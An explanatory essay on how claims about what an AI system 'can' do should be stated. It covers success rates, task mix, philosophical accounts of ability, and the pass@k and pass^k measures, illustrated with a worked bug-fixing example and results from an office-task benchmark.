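# How to state what an AI system can do: success rates, repeated attempts and task difficulty

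## What is claimed when someone says that an AI system "can" do a task?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do a task, such as translating a contract or fixing a bug in a program. Developers say what a model can do when they release it, and critics say what it cannot do when they publish its mistakes. Regulators use these claims to judge whether a system is safe to release, and employers use them to judge whether it could take over part of someone's work. Most of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, in which testers give a system a set of tasks and score what it produces.

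The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the field by an international group of experts, defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform "and how competently it can perform them". Everyday claims tend to mention the task but not the competence. For example, "This AI can fix software bugs" doesn't specify which system the speaker means, which bugs, how often the system succeeds, how many tries it gets, what help it has or who judges the result. People who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether the sentence is true, because they assume different details.

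### The parts of a capability claim

Testers have terms for filling the gaps but no settled practice yet. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) collects the terms that evaluators already use, and most of what follows fits its scheme.

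An evaluator should first specify the name and version of what is being tested, whether anyone has trained it further for a special purpose, and the settings, tools and computing budget it runs with. A model is the trained network alone, while a system is the model together with the tools, instructions and settings someone ran it with. Even in simple arithmetic, a model with access to a calculator program may do sums that the same model gets wrong without one, so a claim about one of these systems can be false of the other.

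A task is a kind of work, which Carro and colleagues describe as a mapping from inputs to outputs. For "fix a software bug", the input is a faulty program with a description of the fault, and the output is a corrected program. An instance is one particular case of the task, such as a specific bug in a specific program. The speaker chooses how broadly to define the task, and a broad label such as "programming" can hide large differences in performance. In March 2025 the programmer Alex Gaynor, in *Generality*, described asking a language model for a music player that would run in a web page, which it produced flawlessly. A few days later the same model failed badly at changing a library he had written in the programming language Rust. Gaynor concluded that people should name the specific tasks a model is useful for, because "good at programming" carries assumptions about human programmers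 that may not hold for a model. His evidence is two anecdotes about an unnamed and now old model, but the unevenness is familiar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it "jagged" and notes that systems able to do a wide range of well-defined tasks still do many others poorly.

An attempt is one independent run of the system on one instance. Two attempts on the same instance may end differently, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The success criterion is the rule that decides whether an attempt succeeds. For a bug fix, it might be that the corrected program passes a set of automatic tests, or that the programmer in charge would accept the change, and a system may meet the easier standard far more often than the stricter one. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Evaluators compute it for a single instance, by running the system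 on it many times, or average it over a set of instances, and readers need to know which they did to interpret the percentage. Evaluators also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. A benchmark is a fixed set of instances with a success criterion and a scoring method, so that different people can test different systems in the same way.

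The right amount of help is harder to specify, because it depends on what the tester wants to learn. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, treats two aims separately. A tester looking for the upper limit of what a model can do may rewrite the instructions repeatedly until the model refuses less and understands the task better. If the tester wants to know how the model would do in ordinary use, the test should resemble that use. Both testers will report what the model "can" do, but their figures may differ widely.

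### One system and four readings

Suppose a company tries a system on 100 software bugs, of which 20 are easy, 60 are ordinary and 20 are hard. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the system has the same success rate on every bug within a group.

| Group | Instances | Success rate on each instance | Expected successes with one attempt per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 98% | 19.6 |
| Ordinary | 60 | 70% | 42 |
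| Hard | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Whole set | 100 | 62.6% on average | 62.6 |

The average success rate of 62.6% depends on the mix of bugs in the set, and the system does not have a 62.6% chance on any single bug. The same system would have averaged 73.8% if the company had collected 60 easy bugs, 20 ordinary ones and 20 hard ones, and 36.6% with 20 easy, 20 ordinary and 60 hard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how people define artificial general intelligence, objects to claims that rest on a chosen list of tasks because performance on the list is only as general as the list, and the party making the claim usually picks it. This need not involve dishonesty, since a team that collects bugs from its own files will get whatever mix the files contain. Statisticians can correct for part of the problem. In a study of 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST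 estimated the difficulty of each question and a "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy on the wider task from which the questions come. That estimate still depends on the questions being a fair sample of the task.

Now take the sentence "this system can fix software bugs". It has at least four readings.

On the universal reading, the claim means that the system can fix nearly every bug. This is false in the example, because a fifth of the bugs are hard and the system fails on each of those 19 times out of 20.

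On the typical reading, the claim is that the system can fix ordinary bugs. This specifies which bugs count but not how often the system must fix them, and the speaker has not given a required success rate. The system fixes an ordinary bug in 70% of attempts, so the claim is true if "can" means "more often than not" and false if it means "nine times in ten".

On the easy-case reading the claim covers only the easy bugs, and at 98% few people would quarrel with it.

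On the existence reading, the claim means only that the system has fixed at least one bug at least once. This is true, but it would also be true of a far worse system. It is true even for the hard group once a single attempt there succeeds, and the company should expect one success if it runs the system once on each of the 20 hard bugs.

So an enthusiast and a sceptic can both quote this system's record correctly. The enthusiast reports that it fixes 98% of easy bugs and most bugs overall, and perhaps that it has fixed one from the hardest group. The sceptic reports that 37.4% of all attempts fail and that the system fails on hard bugs 95% of the time. They contradict each other when the enthusiast shortens the record to "it can fix bugs" and the sceptic to "it can't".

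The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. Someone who says that a system cannot fix bugs nearly always means that it cannot fix all of them, or cannot be trusted with ordinary ones. On the existence reading, the claim would be that the system never fixes any bug, which a single success would refute. A sceptic who meant the weaker claim can reasonably object that a single success does not refute it.

### Sentences that tolerate exceptions

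Ordinary language is also full of general sentences that give no quantity, such as "dogs bark". Linguists and philosophers call them generics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* explains, "all", "most" and "some" can answer the question of how many ravens are black, but "ravens are black" cannot. Generics can also be true despite exceptions. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (2025) gives the example of one boy who does not play with trucks, which refutes "all boys play with trucks" but not "boys play with trucks".

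Generics vary widely in how many exceptions they allow. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* gives a range from none ("ants are insects") through about half ("ducks lay eggs") to about 99% ("sharks attack people"). People also reject some generics that are true of most cases. According to the encyclopedia, more than 90% of humans are right-handed, yet people reject "humans are right-handed", while they accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" even though only about one tick in a hundred does.

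Capability claims resemble generics such as "dogs bark" in that they specify no quantity, but the comparison is loose in two respects. First, "this system fixes bugs" is about one individual, which makes it closer to "Mary smokes after work". The encyclopedia calls such sentences habituals and notes that many linguists analyse them in the same way as generics. Second, "can" expresses ability, which "dogs bark" does not, and philosophers have separate accounts of ability. Harding and Sharadin, for instance, cited in *Just aware enough* (2026), require that a model would reliably succeed if it "tried".

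Philosophers disagree about how to interpret generics such as "ravens are black", and their theories, applied to the example, come close to the four readings. One family of theories holds that the sentence describes what is normally the case, which resembles the typical reading. According to another, the context selects the relevant members of the kind, so that "ducks lay eggs" concerns only fertile females. A speaker who has routine bugs in mind restricts the claim in much the same way. Ariel Cohen proposed that a generic is true if a randomly chosen member is more likely than not to have the property. At 62.6%, the system would satisfy this rule. But Cohen added that the rule must hold within every salient subgroup, and the hard bugs, at 5%, would then make the sentence false. Experiments count against this addition, since adults readily accept generics that hold in only one subgroup. Rachel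 Sterken holds that the quantity itself changes with the occasion. "Cats are black" seems to require all cats when parents are teaching a child what cats are, and only some when a class is listing the colours cats come in. Critics object that this makes generics too flexible, but it fairly describes how the meaning of "can" differs between a product launch and a safety hearing.

Experiments on how people understand these sentences are more worrying than the theories, because they suggest that a sentence people accept on little evidence can lead others to believe much more. In work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, people were often willing to accept a generic about an unfamiliar kind of animal after learning that 50%, 30% or even 10% of the kind had the property, particularly if the property was dangerous or characteristic of the kind. Other people, who heard only the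 generic and had to guess the percentage, gave very high estimates, often 100%.

Newer work qualifies the finding about low thresholds. In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) showed 175 students figures about invented groups of aliens and asked how justified a generic was, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.40 when about 75% of the group had the feature, −0.16 at about 50% and −1.31 at about 25%. Whether the feature was dangerous made only a small difference, and only at the middle level. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, likewise found that earlier work may have overestimated the effect of danger. The students in the 2026 study saw every level of prevalence in turn, which may have made them more careful than someone reading a single headline. On their scale, an average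 of 62.6% would probably fall between neutral and "rather justifiable", where honest people can be expected to disagree. The experiment did not test what hearers infer from a generic, so it does not challenge the finding about inflated estimates.

Speakers and hearers may also differ systematically in how they understand such a claim. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people rated findings from psychology and medicine, some worded as generics ("statins reduce the risk…") and others in the past tense or with a hedge. People took the generics to apply more broadly than the other versions. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by roughly a third of a point and half a point respectively on a five-point scale, whereas experts from other disciplines showed no significant difference from laypeople.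 Knowing the field seems to make the difference. None of the participants judged a sentence about AI, so applying the result to capability claims is an inference, though a plausible one. An engineer who has seen the system fail may say "it can fix bugs" and mean that it often does, while a manager who has not seen the failures may miss that qualification.

### True claims and useful claims

A capability claim can be true without helping anyone make a decision, and a false claim can still help.

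A true claim about what a system can do may be useful for one decision and useless for another. "The system has fixed a hard bug" is true after one success, but a company can learn almost nothing from it about whether to let the system change its programs unsupervised. The average of 62.6% is no more useful to a team whose bugs are all hard, because that team will see about one success in 20 attempts. Yet the same single success could matter a great deal to a security official who fears that an attacker needs to succeed only once.

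A claim can also be strictly false and still guide someone well. "It can't fix hard bugs" is false of a system that fixes 5% of them, but it is sound advice for a programmer who has time for one attempt and no easy way to check the result.

This is why the guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test, and then to define exactly what they are measuring, because that definition limits what they may claim. Even a careful definition does not guarantee that the result will hold outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which existing tests do not reliably reflect how systems perform in real settings, partly because many are out of date or cover a narrow set of tasks. A company whose new bugs differ greatly from the 100 it tested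 could have measured its 62.6% perfectly and still not know how well the system will do next month.

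## What makes a statement of ability true?

The enthusiast and the sceptic in the bug-fixing example agree on every figure and disagree only about what "can" means. Philosophers have long tried to state exactly when a sentence such as "she can swim" is true, mostly because debates about free will depend on whether people can act otherwise than they do. Some researchers now apply the philosophers' answers to AI. A tester would need different evidence depending on which answer they accepted.

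### Ability as possibility

The simplest account, the existence reading, treats ability as a kind of possibility, so a system can do X if there are conditions in which it does X. One success is enough to prove the ability, because whatever has happened must be possible.

In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny objected to the view that "can" means only that there is a possible situation in which someone does the thing. He gave the case of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime. The throw proves that a hit was possible, but the player cannot hit the bull, because he has no way of doing it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reports this case and another of Kenny's that is harder to answer. Given a pack of cards, I can pick out on request a card that is either red or black, since every card is one or the other, but I cannot pick out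 a red card on request, or a black one. On the view Kenny rejects, I would have at least one of the two abilities I lack, because any situation in which I pick a red-or-black card is one in which I pick a red card or a black card. A system that guesses at yes-or-no questions is in much the same position, since it will often be right without being able to pick the right answer.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make a similar point with an imaginary program called UNIFORM. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its choices depend on the text it has received. UNIFORM ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token equally likely. It could therefore produce any answer that a language model produces. Suppose its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the fix for some bug is ten tokens long.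 UNIFORM would write that fix about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so on the bare possibility account it can fix the bug. Harding and Sharadin hold that very few claims of ability are true of UNIFORM, and this seems right.

Defenders of the possibility account can appeal to the philosopher Alfred Mele's distinction between simple ability and intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Someone who rolled a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in the simple sense. In that sense, "it can fix hard bugs" is true after one success.

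Another reply is that "can" always means "can, given certain facts", and that the context determines which facts. Jane can ride her bicycle given her health and training, but not given that someone has stolen it. This explains many disagreements about ability, but it does not solve the problem of the darts player's lucky throw, which happened in the actual circumstances. To solve that problem, the account has to require success across many situations instead of one. Harding and Sharadin believe that most people in machine learning already use a version of this stronger account, on which a model can do X if it does X reliably under some set of conditions.

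### The conditional analysis

A rival tradition, which goes back to David Hume and G. E. Moore, ties ability to the will. On the conditional analysis, a person can do X if trying to do X would lead her to do it. This explains why someone who is sitting down can still walk, and why a lucky throw is weak evidence of ability.

J. L. Austin raised problems for this analysis in 1956, and the standard counterexample is a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have holed the ball if she had tried, yet she surely had the ability to hole it. Similarly, the bug-fixing system fails on about one in 50 attempts at easy bugs. A strict reading of the analysis implies that it could not fix the bug on those occasions, although it would very probably succeed on the next run.

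The analysis also attributes abilities to people who lack them. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose to. *Agents’ Abilities* (Jaster 2020) gives the starker case of a patient in a coma. She would raise her arm if she intended to, because she would have to be awake to form that intention, but she cannot raise it while she is in the coma.

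### Harding and Sharadin's analysis of models

Models raise a further problem, because nobody knows whether a program can try to do anything. Harding and Sharadin keep the conditional form and replace trying with something a tester can check. They start from three requirements, which they illustrate with Kevin, a man who may or may not be able to tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries.

The first is reliability. Kevin may judge one vase correctly by luck, but the more reliably he succeeds, the stronger the evidence that he has the ability.

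An account must also separate competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does with that ability on a given occasion. Kevin keeps his competence in a badly lit room, even if he makes mistakes there. Similarly, a model may fail a question but succeed when it is reworded, and Harding and Sharadin see this as a change in performance only. They identify the model with the trained network and count everything around it, including the prompt, the rule for sampling its output and any filters, as background conditions. Giving two models the same prompt may therefore be an unfair comparison, because the prompt may hold one of them back more than the other.

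Their last requirement is that success must not be a coincidence. Kevin might get every vase right because he has seen them all and memorised the labels. Or he might be sorting the vases by their condition, when the forgeries happen to be the damaged ones. Harding and Sharadin cite real cases of both kinds. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect questions. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, but three shortcuts explained most of its success. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT's performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

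Their definition combines the three requirements. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, the outputs best explained by the aim of doing X reliably succeed at X across instances. When that aim best explains an output, they say for convenience that the model is "trying" to do X, without claiming that it has a will or intentions.

To find out whether an output was aimed at X, the tester alters the input and checks that the output changes when the problem is different (a relevant change) but stays the same when only the wording is different (an irrelevant change). Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the tester replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding should give a different answer. If the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead, the answer should still be 57.

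Suppose the user had first told the model to reply "57" to every question. It gives the right answer, but it will also reply 57 when the tester changes 23 to 24, so it was not adding. Or suppose the user had told it to reply with a random number between 50 and 60. It may still reply 57, but its answer is likely to change when the tester merely replaces "+" with "plus". A model that replied 56 and passed both checks would count as trying to add and failing, because the test doesn't require a correct answer.

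Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure with five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing X and as succeeding at it, and collect many instances.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps under each.
3. Run the model on every instance.
4. Use a test fixed in advance to check whether each output was aimed at X, and discard the outputs that were not.
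5. Conclude that the model can do X if, under at least one set of conditions, it succeeds reliably on the instances that remain. Otherwise conclude that it cannot.

Step 4 can change a verdict. Suppose the company runs its system 100 times on hard bugs and gets 5 successes, and in 94 of the 95 failures the system wrote advice about the bug and left the program alone. The tester discards those 94 outputs, which leaves 5 successes in 6 real attempts and raises the success rate from 5% to 83%. The 5% matters to a manager who needs working programs, while the 83% is more useful to an engineer wondering whether better instructions would help, though six attempts are very few. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of instances.

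### Weak points in the analysis

The test for trying works best for tasks like addition, where it is easy to change the wording without changing the problem. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that in translation, almost any change of wording alters the task. Bug fixing is also harder to test, because a bug may have many correct fixes. If the tester renames a variable in the faulty program, the text of the fix will change even when its substance does not, so someone has to judge whether two fixes are the same in substance. The test also cannot distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same outputs. Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may then have to examine the model's internal computations.

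Lehrer's example of the red sweets has a parallel in AI. Developers often train models on human ratings to make them avoid harmful outputs such as hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think that this usually leaves the ability in place and only makes the model less likely to try, since a clever prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try. Most people would then say that the model had lost the ability, even though "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true. Harding and Sharadin concede the problem, and are unsure whether that sentence has a definite truth value when "trying" means so little. They suggest that their account could also require some action leading to X to be practically available to the model, with availability measured by how likely the model is to produce the necessary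 text.

Harding and Sharadin give no figure for how reliably a model must succeed to count as having an ability, and they say that the threshold depends on the ability. In a footnote, they remark that for harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if there is any situation at all in which the model does it. This is sensible advice about risk, but it cannot be a full account of ability, because UNIFORM would also write hate speech in some possible situation and is not dangerous. A single success is alarming when it suggests a success rate that someone could exploit, perhaps by running the system many times. It seems clearer to say that the system has a low success rate at something dangerous, and that a low rate is enough to justify precautions, than to use "can" in a different sense for dangerous abilities.

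### Ability as a matter of degree

Jaster's own account defines ability in terms of success rates. An agent can do X if she does X in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. The golfer therefore has the ability despite her missed putt, and the darts player lacks it despite his hit. The patient lacks the ability to raise her arm, because while she is in a coma there are no situations in which she intends to raise it, and so no proportion to calculate. A model that could never try to produce hate speech would lack that ability for the same reason, which seems right. But Jaster writes about agents with intentions, so applying her account to a model requires a substitute for intending, such as Harding and Sharadin's test.

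An advantage of this account is that it allows for degrees. Jaster distinguishes reliability, or how often someone succeeds, from achievement, or how good the performance is. People usually judge archers by reliability and pianists by achievement. She combines the two in what she calls a toy model:

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

The weighted success rate, SR, is mR + nA, where R is reliability, A is achievement, and m and n are the weights that the context gives them. Achievement is the average quality over all attempts, with failures counted as zero. For example, one system might fix 70% of bugs perfectly, so that R and A are both 0.7. Another might fix 90% of bugs, but with a quality of 0.6 per fix, so that R is 0.9 and A is 0.54. The second system scores higher if reliability counts double (2.34 to 2.10), but the first scores higher if achievement does (2.10 to 1.98). People who rank the two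 systems differently may therefore disagree only about how much reliability and quality matter.

The context also sets the threshold for "can". Jaster describes a poor driver who may truly say that she can drive when someone needs a car moved across an empty car park, and that she can't when the car has to cross a crowded city. Her skill is the same in both conversations. This fits the way people talk, but nobody can check such a claim until the speaker says what counts as "sufficient" and "relevant".

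### Capability as a response to demands

A success rate can also hide what people want to measure. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (2026) that a capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. An untouched glass is still fragile, because it would break if struck hard enough. An engineer measures its fragility by finding the force at which it breaks, and would learn much less from the share of glasses that broke in an arbitrary collection of accidents.

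Philosophers had already tried to explain human abilities as dispositions. On one such view, a person can do X if she is disposed to do X when she tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this view shares some of the conditional analysis's problems. Voudouris and colleagues define a capability without mentioning trying, as how the probability of success changes with the demands of the task. They write this as p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour of interest, π is the measurable properties of the task and its setting, and θ is the properties of the system. The tester keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how often v occurs.

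In Voudouris and colleagues' arithmetic example, the tester would vary the number of steps in a problem, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The result is a curve or surface that shows where the system starts to fail. They reserve "propensity" for behaviour that varies with incentives. A model that refuses a request it could fulfil has the capability but a low propensity. This distinction is close to the one Harding and Sharadin draw between succeeding and trying.

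They illustrate the problem with averages by imagining people who want to measure the temperature of a cup of tea but have no theory of heat. These people dip eight things into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and their own hands. Five of the eight react, so they announce that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The figure rises when the tea is hotter, but it also depends on which objects they happened to use. The bug-fixing system's average of 62.6% has the same defect.

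The separate rates of 98%, 70% and 5% come closer to what Voudouris and colleagues want, but only if the company sorted the bugs without looking at how the system did, for example by the number of files a fix must change. If the company called a bug "hard" because the system had failed on it, then "it fails on hard bugs" is true only by definition. The main objection to the proposal is that it requires knowledge researchers do not yet have. Voudouris and colleagues accept that there is no mature theory of what makes problems difficult for AI systems, and they present their arithmetic case as an illustration, without results.

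### General and specific abilities

Some disputes about what a system can do are about how much of its situation to take into account. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability, which requires being in a position to serve now.

Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to content filters, programs that check a model's outputs and block the harmful ones. Suppose that a model could write convincing fraudulent emails, but a filter that worked perfectly, unlike real ones, stopped any from reaching users. The model would keep its general ability but lack the ability specific to that deployment. So "it can write fraudulent emails" would be true of the model but false of the system that includes the filter. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass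 is still fragile, and a violent enough shake may break it. A safety tester therefore has reason to examine both the model and the filter.

A person or model can also have only the specific ability. If Kevin has memorised a large number of vases, an auctioneer who sells only those vases can safely employ him, although he would be useless with a vase he had never seen. A model that has memorised the answers to a fixed list of customers' questions is just as useful, as long as customers ask only those questions.

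### Verdicts on the bug-fixing system

The accounts agree on much in practice. All except the bare possibility account require more than one lucky success, and none allows a score on a single fixed set of instances to define an ability. Harding and Sharadin still regard benchmarks as perhaps the most important part of testing, while Voudouris and colleagues think that benchmark averages do not measure capabilities at all. Yet both groups would do similar work, changing the inputs systematically and observing what happens.

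The accounts give different answers when someone wants a plain yes or no. The table assumes the company has tested the system in only one set-up.

| Account | "It can fix ordinary bugs" (70%) | "It can fix hard bugs" (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility | True | True |
| Conditional analysis, read strictly | False, since it sometimes tries and fails | False |
| Harding and Sharadin | Depends on the reliability required and on which outputs were real attempts | Not shown, though discarding outputs or changing the set-up could reverse this |
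| Jaster | True wherever 70% is sufficient | False unless the context sets a very low threshold |
| Voudouris and colleagues | No yes or no: report how success changes with the demands of the bug | The same |

The claim that the system can fix the easy bugs seems true on every account except the strict conditional analysis, but that depends on why the system succeeds. Suppose the fixes for all 20 easy bugs were on public websites and the model had memorised them. The success rate would still be 98%. Harding and Sharadin would discard those successes and deny that the model has the general ability, while allowing that the system is useful to a company that only ever meets those 20 bugs. The company could test for memorisation by writing new easy bugs of the same kind and checking whether the system still fixes nearly all of them.

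## What do success rates, pass@k and pass^k measure?

Most accounts of ability are based on how often a system succeeds, but two systems with the same success rate can behave very differently. Suppose systems A and B both have a 50% success rate on the same test. A solves half of the instances every time and never solves the others, while B has a 50% chance of solving any instance on each attempt. If the testers allow only one attempt per instance, both systems will score about 50% and the testers won't be able to tell them apart.

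The difference appears when the testers repeat the test. After ten attempts per instance, System A has still solved only half of the set. System B has solved almost every instance at least once, because it fails all ten attempts on only about one instance in a thousand. If the testers count only the instances that a system solved on all ten attempts, System A still scores 50%, while System B scores about 0.1%.

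| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in ten attempts (pass@10) | 50% | 99.9% |
| Ten successes in ten attempts (pass^10) | 50% | 0.1% |

System A would suit someone who knows in advance which half of the tasks it can handle, while System B would suit someone who can recognise a correct answer and easily try again.

### How the two measures work

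Let p be a system's success rate on one instance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed is p^k. Evaluators work out these chances for each instance and then average them over the set:

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average of p^k

With k = 1, both measures equal the average success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, and pass^k falls or stays level. For very large k, pass@k approaches the share of instances the system has any chance of solving, and pass^k approaches the share on which it never fails. Anyone who quotes either figure therefore has to give k as well.

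*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) traces the pass@k criterion to 2019 research on program writing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Mark Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard way of estimating it. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which a system uses tools to serve simulated customers under a company's rules.

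A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can generate ten programs and keep the one that works, so pass@k is a suitable measure. Pass^k is more suitable for customer service, where a customer who asks for a refund has one conversation and the next customer with the same request should get the same result. Hamdi and colleagues add that pass@k does not show whether the system could pick out its own correct attempt, so someone else may have to find it.

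### Estimating them from a few runs

In practice nobody knows p. The company can only run its system n times on a bug and count the successes, c. To estimate pass^k, it considers every way of choosing k of those n runs and works out the share of these groups in which every run succeeded. Mathematicians write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n, k) possible groups, and C(c, k) of them contain only successes. Similarly, C(n − c, k) groups contain only failures, and every other group has at least one success. For one instance, the estimates are therefore:

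pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Hamdi and colleagues give the example of three successes in five attempts, with k = 3. There are ten ways to choose three of the five attempts. Only one of these contains all three successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 10%. All ten contain at least one success, because only two attempts failed, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. That 100% is only an estimate from five attempts. A system with a true success rate of 60% would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

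Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions of the test. Any k of the n runs are k independent attempts, so the chance that all of them succeed is p^k. Averaging the results over every possible group of k runs keeps the same expected value and uses all the data.

Suppose a system succeeds in eight of ten runs and the company wants to estimate pass^8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from the ten, and only one contains no failures, so the unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the power k is simpler but biased, and here it gives 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

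The gap arises because the shortcut is equivalent to drawing eight times from the ten runs and putting each run back before the next draw, so the same success can count more than once, as if it were a new attempt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that the shortcut overstates pass^k on average, because an unusually good set of runs raises the kth power of the success rate by more than an equally bad set lowers it.

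The system's true pass^8 may be well above 2.2%. If its true success rate on the bug is 80%, its true pass^8 is 16.8%, yet the most likely result of ten runs is eight successes, which gives the 2.2% estimate. The unbiased estimate would have been 20% with nine successes, 100% with ten, and zero with seven or fewer. Over many sets of ten runs at an 80% success rate, these estimates average 16.8%, the true value, while the shortcut averages 28.7%.

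The unbiased estimator therefore varies widely on a single instance and is useful only when averaged over many. Some evaluators prefer the shortcut because it still gives hard instances a small score when c is less than k. This is reasonable for ranking weak systems, but pass^k values from the two methods are not comparable.

### What averages hide

The bug-fixing system's expected results over ten attempts at each bug look like this:

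| Group | Average success rate | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy bugs | 98% | nearly 100% | 81.7% |
| 60 ordinary bugs | 70% | nearly 100% | 2.8% |
| 20 hard bugs | 5% | 40.1% | nearly 0% |
| All 100 bugs | 62.6% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
| All 100 bugs, if each had a 62.6% success rate | 62.6% | 99.99% | 0.9% |

The last two rows have the same average but differ greatly on the other measures. For a given average, differences between instances always lower pass@k and raise pass^k. The hard bugs lower pass@10 because six in ten of them would still be unfixed after ten attempts. The easy bugs account for about 16 of the 18 percentage points of pass^10, while the ordinary bugs, which make up most of the set, contribute less than two.

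The average of 62.6% is not enough to calculate pass@10 or pass^10. Depending on how the successes are spread across tasks, pass@10 could be anywhere from 62.6% to 99.99%, and pass^10 anywhere from 0.9% to 62.6%.

Two attempts per bug are enough to estimate how much a system's success rate p varies between bugs. Pass^2 is the average of p², so subtracting the square of the average success rate gives the variance of p. For the bug-fixing system, pass^2 is 48.7% and the square of 62.6% is 39.2%. The variance is therefore about 0.095, a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

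Pass^k describes k attempts at the same instance, but people can also misread it as the chance of finishing k different jobs in a row. If the company gives the system ten different bugs, drawn at random from a large stock with the same mix, the chance that it fixes all ten on the first attempt is 0.626^10, or 0.9%, compared with a pass^10 of 18.0%.

### Rankings that depend on the measure

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured these differences on a benchmark called Thinkingbox-Bench. It contains 507 pieces of office work, such as refunding an order, changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The system talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows a written policy and uses tools that change a database. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends up with every required change and no others, and a few instances also have rules for the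 final reply. Li and colleagues gave each of 18 models 20 attempts at every instance. Five of the results are:

| Model | Average success rate | Solved at least once in 20 attempts | Solved in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

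The last column divides the number of instances that a model solved every time by 507, which is the unbiased estimate of pass^20. Li and colleagues say they used the shortcut for their own pass^20 figures, most of which are higher, such as 17.6% for Kimi K3. But their figure for Claude Opus 5 matches the plain count of 241 instances, so the counts make a fairer comparison.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are a close real-world match for System A and System B. Their averages differ by about one point, well within the margin of error. Astra solved 231 instances every time, never solved 147, and had mixed results on 129. Kimi K3 solved 68 every time, never solved 31, and had mixed results on 408. Of the five models in the table, Kimi K3 was the most likely to solve an instance at least once and the least likely to solve it every time.

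A higher average may also come from only one kind of improvement. Milletarì and Kundu, who both worked on Thinkingbox, compared the open model Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on separate tasks of the same kind. Li and colleagues report that the training raised its average from 51.7% to 60.8%, but Milletarì and Kundu found no statistically clear difference in pass@5 and almost none in pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do sometimes.

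Although the average improved, the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 banking instances. It rose on 69 and stayed the same on seven. Some of these changes are surely due to chance, since only 46 of the 97 were large enough for a 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. But a company that relied on the original model for one of the 28 could be worse off with the improved one.

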